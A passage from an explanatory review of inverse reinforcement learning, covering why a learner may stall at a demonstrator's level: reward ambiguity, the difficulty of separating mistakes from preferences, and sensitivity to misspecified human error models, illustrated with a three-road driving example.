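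The fast demonstrator already drives at the maximum speed, which no policy can exceed, so $v^*$ is zero and the theorem guarantees no improvement. The learner improved anyway, but it still had 0.5 collisions per second, while the learner with no demonstrator had none. To play the game well, the learner must at least match the demonstrator on every feature, and it can't avoid every car while keeping up with a reckless driver's speed.

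After watching the bad demonstrator, the learner drove the same way as it did with no demonstrations. Its good driving came from the designer's knowledge that speed is good and that collisions and grass are bad. In the three-road example, knowing that a higher road score is better is enough to pick the best road without observing any of the driver's trips. Changing the objective raised the learner's return on the same demonstrations, as the first explanation predicts, but it did so by adding information that the demonstrations lacked.

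Syed and Schapire show that a designer who doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and their algorithm mimics the demonstrator again. In the earlier example, the policy at (0.7, 0.6) gains 0.2 and 0.1 on the original features and loses 0.2 and 0.1 on the reversed ones, so the opponent can always make it lose. Including just one feature both ways has the same effect on that feature alone. For example, if the designer doesn't know whether driving on the grass is a fault or the purpose of the trip, the safest learner spends as much time on the grass as the demonstrator did.

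## The data as the cause: mistakes and preferences look alike in behaviour

More footage may not show a designer whether driving on the grass is a fault or the purpose of the trip. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that the problem can remain even with perfect data. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open, and very tough even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy world.

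Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but the table already predicts perfectly. A learner that acts on the table copies the person exactly. Christiano writes that a perfectly accurate model leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the three-road driver, the learner must keep the trips down the good road and drop the rest, so it needs some account of which trips were mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" because it determines how the learner's behaviour differs from the demonstrator's.

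Predictive accuracy can't show which model of the driver's errors is correct. Suppose one model gives the three roads values of 1, 0 and −1 and has the driver take a road half as often for each one-unit drop in value. Another gives them values of −1, 0 and 1 and has the driver take a road twice as often for each one-unit drop. Both predict that the driver takes the roads in the ratio 4:2:1, so observing more trips can't distinguish them. If the first set of values is correct, a learner that chooses the best road by those values gets a reward of 1, and a learner that chooses by the second set gets −1.

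Christiano also doubts that anyone can write the error model by hand. Existing models mostly add random noise to the person's choices or to the observations of them, whereas human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising might be reproductive success, which nobody wants a helpful machine to pursue. He suspects, without offering a proof, that describing human imperfections is no easier than describing human behaviour in full.

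### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's skill, biases and carelessness. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

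$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$.

Their policies take one definite action in each state, so the three-road driver now follows a weekly routine, taking the good road from Monday to Thursday, the middling road on Friday and Saturday, and the bad road on Sunday. The proportions are still 4:2:1, and the average true return per day is still 3/7. Each of the following pairs fits the routine perfectly. Where rewards tie, the learner chooses at random.

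| Planner | Reward | What a learner trained on the reward does | Average true return per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for the road the driver takes that day, 0 for the others | Copies the driver | 0.43 |
| Anti-rational | −1 for the road the driver takes that day, 0 for the others | Avoids the driver's road | −0.21 |
| Indifferent | 0 for every road | Picks any road | 0 |
| Careful until Thursday, careless afterwards | 1, 0, −1 for good, middling, bad | Takes the good road | 1 |
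| The reverse of the careful-then-careless planner | −1, 0, 1 for good, middling, bad | Takes the bad road | −1 |

The fully rational planner always picks the action with the highest reward, and the anti-rational planner picks the one with the lowest. The indifferent planner ignores the reward and follows the routine. Armstrong and Mindermann call these three planner-reward pairs degenerate because anyone can build them from the policy without learning anything about the person.

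The fully rational pair holds the learner to the demonstrator's level, because its reward justifies every trip, including the one down the bad road. The other pairs put the learner anywhere from −1 to 1. So when mistakes and preferences look alike, the learner's performance depends on an assumption about the planner that the behaviour can't confirm. The ambiguity alone doesn't imply that the learner will end up level with the demonstrator.

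For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward. One such planner outputs the policy whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Nor can a learner protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann take over an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which states that for any policy $\pi$

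$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Regret}(\pi', R)$$

If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the worst possible regret in a single choice of road is 2. A learner that picks by coin toss between two roads, one worth 1 and the other −1, gets an average reward of 0 and has a regret of 1, half the maximum. With three roads, a learner that picks at random has a worst-case regret of 4/3.

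### Why preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help

Occam's razor is the rule of preferring the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails to distinguish mistakes from preferences, even though a reward for "taking whichever road the driver takes that day" looks contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object.

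Their argument starts from the fact that any pair that fits the policy can also generate it: apply the planner to the reward. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Now take the shortest program for the policy. A few more symbols turn it into the indifferent planner, and the zero reward costs almost nothing. A few symbols also turn it into a reward for following the policy, and the fully rational planner is a short search for the largest number. Two minus signs then give the anti-rational pair. If $K$ is complexity and $c$ is the cost of these extra instructions, then for every pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

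$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. The same bound holds for the other two degenerate pairs. All three are within $c$ of the simplest explanation available.

A similar trick reverses any explanation. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that treats a reward $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the reversed pair fits whenever the original does, at the cost of two minus signs. If the intended pair describes someone who seeks comfort with some skill, there is a pair of nearly equal complexity in which the same person seeks discomfort and is bad at it.

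Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, which runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the zero reward, and penalising only complicated planners favours the fully rational planner. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but using the indifferent pair in some states and the fully rational pair in the rest could still meet that requirement.

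Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair, the one people would accept as a fair account of someone's goals and failings, is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair also depends on contested judgements about what is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a gambling puzzle, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. And people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates goals from errors.

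### What the theorem leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann label this last step a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. The biases show that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the intended pair may not be more complex than the shortest program that generates the behaviour. If the behaviour comes from something in the brain that pursues goals imperfectly, that program might contain the intended pair. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because we would have to build them from the intended pair, and Occam's razor would narrowly favour the intended pair. The disagreements about rationality are better evidence for the conjecture. If two people can divide the same behaviour into goals and errors differently, each division seems to contain information that the behaviour lacks.

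The result about reversed pairs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if every degenerate pair could be excluded with the razor, the descriptions of the intended reward and its opposite would still differ in length by only a few symbols. That difference can matter, because under the usual weighting each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten bits make the odds about 1,000 to 1. But the proof gives no reason to expect the shorter description to be the right one.

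This argument depends on the programming language used to measure length. In a contrived language, the single symbol "0" could stand for the intended pair, which would then be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as negation and picking the largest number, have short programs. They acknowledge that defining a reasonable language in general is an open problem. They also accept that IRL can work well on well-specified problems, but they claim that behaviour and simplicity together can't establish a person's reward function, however powerful the algorithm.

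### Hidden information, missing options and long plans

An observer can also go wrong in more ordinary ways, such as misjudging what a person knows, can do or is planning. Steinhardt and Evans describe the effects of such mistakes in an essay on IRL with mis-specified models, meaning models that don't include the truth among their possibilities.

If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew the opening hours will infer that they wanted a walk, so it treats a mistake as a preference. The opposite error arises when the person knows more than the observer. A driver who takes a bad road on Sundays because the radio has warned of accidents on the other roads is choosing sensibly, but the choice looks like a mistake. An algorithm can also misread preferences when it doesn't know which options are available. If the other roads are closed on Sundays and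 the algorithm thinks they are open, it may infer that the driver is keen to avoid them.

In another example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99% of the days. A model with the right goal but a small error in how the task leads to it might predict less accurately, so choosing the more accurate model could mean choosing the wrong reward. If a shortcut to the goal then appeared, a learner with that reward would ignore it and carry on with the boring task, missing the kind of improvement that IRL should make possible.

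Steinhardt and Evans simulated a related case, in which a person has nine days to finish a tedious task and waits until the last day. Two algorithms were given the same behaviour and differed only in the mistakes they allowed for. The first assumed that the person was rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished on the last day, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the immediate present, and never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

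A hidden belief can even reverse the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats everything Bob could hold except four tens, but Bob has been betting as if his cards were very strong. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. Her call is rational either way, yet the two rewards are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows Bob's hand would normally show which goal she has, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this test already relies on assumptions about how people behave.

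Researchers who study real drivers face the same difficulty. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL and imitation learning for route and activity choice, warns that if a model omits part of the traveller's situation, the learned reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs and constraints. The review also warns that good predictions alone do not support claims about behaviour.

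More detailed records, such as the café's opening hours or which roads were open, would correct many of these errors. Steinhardt and Evans give one case that more observation would not fix. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked became available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations. Most people would still hesitate to conclude that a helpful assistant should offer him cigarettes, because of what they know about addiction. Steinhardt and Evans doubt that anyone can easily express this knowledge as formal assumptions.

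### Ambiguity with a demonstrator who makes no mistakes

Reward ambiguity also arises when the planner is known and the demonstrator is optimal, as Ng and Russell's all-zero reward showed. This older problem has different consequences for the ceiling. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out its extent for a demonstrator who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus of known strength $\lambda$. Such a demonstrator varies its actions, as the three-road driver does, but in a way that the observer understands. The rewards that explain a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

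$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

where $v$ can assign any number to each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free.

In a one-off choice of road, $v$ just adds the same constant to every road. With $\lambda = 1/\ln 2$, the rewards are always one unit apart, in the right order. In longer tasks, $v$ moves credit between an action and the places it leads to. Along any trajectory these adjustments cancel, leaving only the starting state:

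$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[v(s_t) - \gamma v(s_{t+1})\right] = v(s_0)$$

Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and all the candidate rewards rank policies identically in that environment. A learner that drops the entropy bonus and maximises any of these rewards will find the policy with the highest true return. It will do better than the varied demonstrator, so this ambiguity doesn't limit the learner to the demonstrator's level.

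As in the example of the closed road, the ambiguity does harm when the environment changes. Suppose a bakery is at the end of the good road and $\gamma = 1/2$. The true rewards are 1, 0 and −1 for the roads and 0 for the bakery. Setting $v = 4$ at the bakery and 0 elsewhere gives alternative rewards of −1, 0 and −1 for the roads and 4 for the bakery. The good road still returns $-1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4) = 1$, and every route has the same return under both sets of rewards. If the bakery moves to the end of the bad road, that road returns 1 under the alternative rewards and the good road returns −1. A learner trained on the alternative rewards therefore takes the bad road and gets a true return of −1.

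Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when ambiguity matters. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward $R$ would produce and $g(R)$ the result we want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*)$$

for every reward $R'$. Before the bakery moves, the driver's demonstrations pass this test for the purpose of finding the best road. They fail it for the town in which the bakery has moved.

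More data can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this idea for two optimal demonstrators who share a reward but act in different environments. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned reward can sometimes transfer to a new environment even when the data don't identify it fully. The paper also reports a recent result that a reward is exactly identifiable if the observer knows one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state.

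These repairs depend on knowing the planner, meaning how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Skalse and colleagues treat the planner as fixed when they write the data as $f(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises when the planner can vary too. Seeing the driver in the second town would show whether the bakery was the attraction if we trusted the driver to pursue it competently. But an observer who doesn't know the planner could watch the driver in any number of towns and still explain every trip with an indifferent planner and a reward of zero.

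### Adding the missing assumptions openly

To make it possible to infer goals, Armstrong and Mindermann call for normative assumptions. These are assumptions, not drawn from observation, about what people want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even a small one can be enough. If we assume that the three-road driver chooses better roads more often than worse ones, the proportions 4:2:1 rank the roads correctly and a learner can earn 1. Steinhardt and Evans mention another candidate, giving more weight to choices that people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. They add that turning such ideas into practical and safe algorithms remains difficult.

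In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) assume that the demonstrator is still learning the task. In one version of this assumption, the demonstrator's average regret per step shrinks towards zero over time. For a repeated choice like the driver's, it is then enough to predict that all the reward lies on the action the demonstrator took last. If a learner acts on this prediction at every step, its total regret exceeds the demonstrator's by at most a constant.

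Suppose a driver new to the area takes the bad road for 10 days, the middling road for 20 and the good road for 70. The demonstrations earn 0.6 a day on average. A learner that starts after day 100 and follows the method takes the good road and earns 1 a day. It beats that average by using the order of the trips to infer which were mistakes. But it only copies what the driver ended up doing, and the guarantee that this is close to optimal comes entirely from the assumption.

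Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, under this assumption alone, any method of estimating the full reward has a case in which its average error never shrinks towards zero. The observer can recover the reward values themselves, after fixing a constant such as their total, if the demonstrator is assumed to become Boltzmann-rational, with a known constant β, as its estimates of the reward improve.

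Stating assumptions in this way answers Christiano's challenge for demonstrators who satisfy them, such as a driver who discovers better roads. A smoker who values his health but never quits does not satisfy them, but his behaviour could look the same as that of someone who tried the alternatives and settled on smoking as the best. Someone has to judge which description is right before the theorem can help. Other researchers try to learn the error model from data, but they also need a starting assumption or some cases in which they already know the reward.

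### Narrow tasks and failed attempts

Christiano accepts that the problem can be solved in sufficiently narrow domains, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. His example is driving from one point to another, which he contrasts with designing a city, running a company or setting policy. In a narrow task, people mostly agree about what the demonstrator is trying to do, and many mistakes are failures to carry out what the demonstrator intended.

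This concession limits how much of the ceiling the data can explain. If a simple error model is adequate for a driving task or a video game, a learner that uses it properly should be able to outperform a clumsy demonstrator. A ceiling there probably has another cause, such as an objective that rewards matching the demonstrator. Christiano's argument is stronger for tasks where nobody can say what mistake-free performance would look like.

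People routinely work out what others are trying to do from attempts that fail, which suggests another reply. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) cites evidence that even 18-month-old infants do this, and reports two experiments with adults. In the first, 20 participants watched an agent move through a maze towards one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. In one animation, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem without collecting the others it needed, and got stuck at the second door. Participants recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A model that assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational instead shifted its estimate of the goal towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key.

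In the second experiment, 32 participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell a word. When the agent spelled "paer", people inferred that it meant "pear". The Boltzmann-rational model favoured words such as "reap", which took fewer moves to reach from the misspelling. The researchers' alternative model, in which an agent can muddle its goal, plan only a few steps ahead and slip when carrying out its plan, matched people's judgements better overall in both experiments. However, the Boltzmann-rational model did slightly better on simple slips in the maze, and it also did well on short-lived planning errors in the word task.

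These results show that people can separate goals from mistakes and that a program can imitate how they do it, but not that behaviour alone is enough. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from their theorem, which also applies to human observers, that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. The experiments made some of those assumptions explicit. Unlike someone watching Bob smoke, participants had a list of the agent's possible goals, either three gems or five words, so they never had to consider that it might want to be stuck behind a door.

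## The error model as the cause: when an inferred reward lets the learner do better

The adults in the maze and word experiments could separate goals from slips because they already had some idea of how people go wrong. A designer can build such an idea into an IRL algorithm as its error model. If the model is correct, the algorithm infers the true reward from flawed behaviour, and the learner can surpass the demonstrator by maximising that reward without repeating the flaws. On this view, the learner stops at the demonstrator's level when the error model is wrong.

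The usual error model is Boltzmann rationality, which describes the three-road driver exactly. For tasks with many steps, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The constant β measures skill. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches perfection.

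Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, uses a model of this kind to weigh candidate rewards against each other. It doesn't settle on a single reward but gives each candidate a probability, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the probability of a reward $R$ before anyone has seen the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$, and $P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)$ is how likely those demonstrations are under the error model if $R$ is the true reward.

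Suppose an observer knows that β = ln 2 and thinks the good, middling and bad roads are equally likely to be worth 1, 0 and −1 or −1, 0 and 1. A good-road trip has probability 4/7 under the first, correct set of rewards and 1/7 under the reversed set, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the correct rewards by 4. A middling trip doesn't change the odds, and a bad trip divides them by 4. After four good trips, two middling and one bad, the odds are 64 to 1. The bad trip is evidence against the correct rewards, but the observer can still explain it as a mistake, because the model gives such a mistake a probability of 1/7 under those rewards.

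With enough trips, the observer can work out the rewards directly from the frequencies. If $n_i$ is the number of trips down road $i$, then

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{n_i}{n_j}$$

For proportions of 4:2:1, the reward drops by ln 2 / ln 2 = 1 from each road to the next, so the rewards are 1, 0 and −1 up to a constant. An observer who doesn't know β can recover them only up to a positive scale factor, but still ranks the good road highest. A learner that samples roads as the driver does earns 3/7, or about 0.43, on average, while one that always takes the road with the highest inferred reward earns 1.

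The demonstrator can be much worse than this. At β = 0.1, a driver takes the three roads on about 37%, 33% and 30% of trips and earns 0.07, hardly better than choosing at random. With enough trips, the formula still ranks the roads correctly and the learner still earns 1. But it takes roughly 2,300 trips for the good road's expected lead over the middling one to reach two standard errors.

### Random errors and systematic errors

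Suppose the first two frequencies are swapped, perhaps because someone has switched the signs for the good and middling roads. The driver now takes the good, middling and bad roads in the proportions 2:4:1 and earns 2/7 − 1/7 = 1/7, about 0.14. The Boltzmann model treats the driver's most frequent choice as the preferred one and assigns the three roads rewards of 0, 1 and −1. A learner that maximises those rewards always takes the middling road and earns 0. It does worse than the driver, who took the good road on two trips in seven.

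An observer who knew about the signs would reverse the first two frequencies before applying the formula, and the learner would earn 1. The same correction would do harm if the signs were in order:

| Learner | Return after watching the 4:2:1 driver | Return after watching the 2:4:1 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Samples roads as the driver does | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Maximises the reward from the Boltzmann model | 1 | 0 |
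| Maximises the reward from the switched-signs model | 0 | 1 |

The learner optimises the inferred reward, so it always takes the road that scores highest. This removes the driver's errors if they are random, but if they consistently favour one wrong road, the learner takes that road on every trip.

Some systematic errors do no damage. A driver who takes the good, middling and bad roads in proportions of 4:1:2 wrongly prefers the bad road to the middling one and earns 2/7, but the Boltzmann model still ranks the good road first and the learner earns 1. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that, given unlimited data and a demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally, the Boltzmann model leads to the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator's most frequent action in each state is optimal.

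If the most frequent action is optimal in every state, a learner could do the task perfectly by copying that action, without inferring a reward. IRL has an advantage over copying when data are scarce or when the reward uses features that many states share. For example, suppose a driver faces ten junctions, each offering a good, a middling and a bad road, worth 1, 0 and −1. The driver chooses them in the proportions 4:2:1 at nine junctions and 2:4:1 at the tenth, for an average return of 0.4 per junction. Copying the most frequent choice at each junction earns 0.9. An algorithm that fits one reward to each type of road pools the trips into 38 good, 22 middling and 10 bad, ranks the types correctly and earns 1. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't cover this case, because a Boltzmann-rational driver with one reward per type of road would behave the same way at every junction. Pooling would not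 help if the driver made the same mistake at most of the junctions.

The theorem also concerns only the best policy. For the learned reward to rank every policy correctly, the Boltzmann model can have no error except a wrong value of β, and the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal must be exactly right. The causal-entropy model is a version of the maximum-entropy assumption for environments with chance events. Skalse and Abate repeat in their later paper on partial identifiability that this model ranks policies correctly only if its sole error is the weight on the entropy bonus.

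### A wrong time horizon

An error model also assumes a discount factor for the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. They call the result about discounting surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. The guarantee they consider is strict because it requires exactly the right policies for every possible reward. They expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, but they don't prove it.

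A deliberately wrong discount factor can even help when demonstrations are scarce. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that uses a discount factor $\gamma$ smaller than the true one, $\gamma_0$. With $N$ recorded state-action pairs, they prove that the learner's loss compared with the demonstrator is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

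$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}\,R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $|S|$ the number of states and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal at $\gamma$. A short-sighted learner has fewer policies to choose from, so it is less likely to overfit a handful of examples. The left-hand term therefore shrinks as $\gamma$ falls, while the right-hand term, the cost of short-sightedness, grows.

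The bound explains the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing a discount factor. If the true discount factor is 0.99, using 0.9 reduces the multiplier in front of the square root from 20,000 to 200. But it also adds a penalty of 90 times the largest reward, when the highest possible return is only 100 times that reward. Xu and colleagues instead choose the discount factor by cross-validation, testing each value on demonstrations kept out of training. They report that experiments on four tasks support their analysis. Their demonstrator is optimal, so the improved learner gets closer to the demonstrator's level but can't exceed it.

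### How accurate the learned reward has to be

Brown and colleagues, in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, state a condition that guarantees a learner will beat the average demonstration. Let the learned reward be $\hat R = w^\top\phi$, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $\epsilon(s) = R^*(s) - \hat R(s)$ be its error in state $s$, and $\|\epsilon\|_\infty$ the largest such error, ignoring sign, in any state. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward, and let $\epsilon_\Phi$ be the largest difference between any of its feature expectations and the learner's. The learner beats the average demonstration if

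$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D} \mid R^*) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

The left-hand side is the demonstrator's gap to the optimum. The right-hand side is a limit on the learner's gap, so if the demonstrator's gap is larger, the learner must be ahead. To see where the limit comes from, split the true reward into the learned reward and its error:

$$J(\pi^* \mid R^*) - J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) = w^\top(\Phi_{\pi^*} - \Phi_{\hat\pi}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \epsilon(s_t)\Big]$$

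The term with the weights is at most $\epsilon_\Phi$. Each sum of errors is at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose $\epsilon_\Phi$ = 0.1 and the largest reward error is 0.01. The demonstrator must fall short of the optimum by more than 0.1 + 0.02/0.1 = 0.3 at γ = 0.9, and by more than 0.1 + 0.02/0.01 = 2.1 at γ = 0.99. But the largest possible return also grows with the horizon. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that return is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so the shortfall must exceed 3% of it in the first case and 2.1% in the second.

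The difficulty is $\epsilon_\Phi$, which measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the optimal policy's. Setting it to 0.1 assumes that the learner already collects nearly the same features as the policy that is best under a reward the learner can't see. At γ = 0.99 this is demanding, since feature totals can reach 100. Brown and colleagues reply that if the learned reward is perfect, reinforcement learning can make $\epsilon_\Phi$ small. But $\epsilon_\Phi$ can be large even when the learner does well. If two roads are almost equally good and the learner takes the slightly worse one, its features may differ completely from the best policy's, though its return is almost as high.

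If the learner fully maximises its learned reward, a standard argument removes $\epsilon_\Phi$, so beating the demonstrator depends only on the accuracy of the learned reward. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes any policy's return by at most $\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, and the learner does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward. Its gap to $\pi^*$ under the true reward is therefore at most $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$, and the thresholds in the example drop to 0.2 and 2.

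We can test this simpler condition on the three roads, where γ = 0 because there is only one choice. If each learned reward for the original driver is wrong by at most 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. That driver's gap is 4/7, which is above the threshold, so the learner is guaranteed to do better than the driver. For the driver with the switched signs, the Boltzmann model's largest error is 1, so the threshold is 2. The gap of 6/7 is below that, so there is no guarantee, and the learner does worse than the driver. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With learned rewards of 10, 3 and 2, the error on the good road is 9, but the learner still takes that road every time.

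### From a small modelling error to a large reward error

Whether the learned reward is accurate enough depends on how sensitive it is to flaws in the error model. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one about this sensitivity. Both measure the flaw by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives the demonstrator's exact action probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities move away from them.

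The discouraging theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any error model and any set of demonstrations, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes in every state, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The squared distance between the two sets of reward parameters is more than half the largest distance possible. Every recorded action is the one this demonstrator was most likely to take, so unlucky data can't explain the error. The proof changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact recorded actions, which hardly affects the overall distribution. Hong and colleagues consider such a demonstrator contrived.

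Hong and colleagues' encouraging theorem assumes that action probabilities respond smoothly to the reward, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between model and demonstrator, where $c$ measures the strength of the assumption. Halving the divergence therefore halves the bound. They acknowledge that the assumption fails in some simple navigation tasks. They also assume that the correct model would identify a unique reward, which sets aside reward ambiguity.

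They tested the prediction in three small grid worlds where the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future, while the observer assumed ordinary noisy behaviour. Small divergences led to small reward errors throughout. They then collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a model on the combined records to imitate the players. The observer had to infer the pad's position, which was the unknown reward parameter. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were competent pilots would tend to place the pad too close to the middle, and a learner trained on that reward would then land there instead of on the actual pad.

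As Hong and colleagues gradually moved the observer's model from near-perfect play towards the clone of the human players, the error in the inferred position fell. This is good evidence that improving the model helps, at least when only one number is unknown. It doesn't show how to find a better model, because they built the clone from the players' behaviour on tasks where the researchers already knew the answer. They also measured only the error in the reward, not how well a learner trained on it would land.

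Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues agree that this can happen, so the disagreement is about how often real demonstrators resemble the bad cases, and data from ten Lunar Lander players can't settle that.

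### Mistakes that reveal more than good behaviour

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, compared many kinds of mistake under controlled conditions. They started from the equation that defines optimal behaviour and altered one part at a time. Changing the transition probabilities produced a demonstrator with optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the discounting produced a short-sighted one. They simulated each demonstrator in 20 random environments with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. These environments were small enough to apply Bayes' rule exactly, so any failure came from the error model or the behaviour, not from an imperfect search.

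When the observer wrongly assumed that a systematically biased demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, it could end up with less accurate beliefs than it started with. In a grid-world example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the few steps they plan ahead. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice is evidence that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

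With a correct model, by contrast, the learner could infer more from a biased demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one. This held at some strength of every type of bias except one based on loss aversion. The three-road example shows why, since the driver who takes all three roads reveals their full ranking and the one who always takes the good road does not. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks perfect behaviour contains no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behaviour identifies it completely.

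The same pattern appeared in a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake when their reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged normally otherwise.

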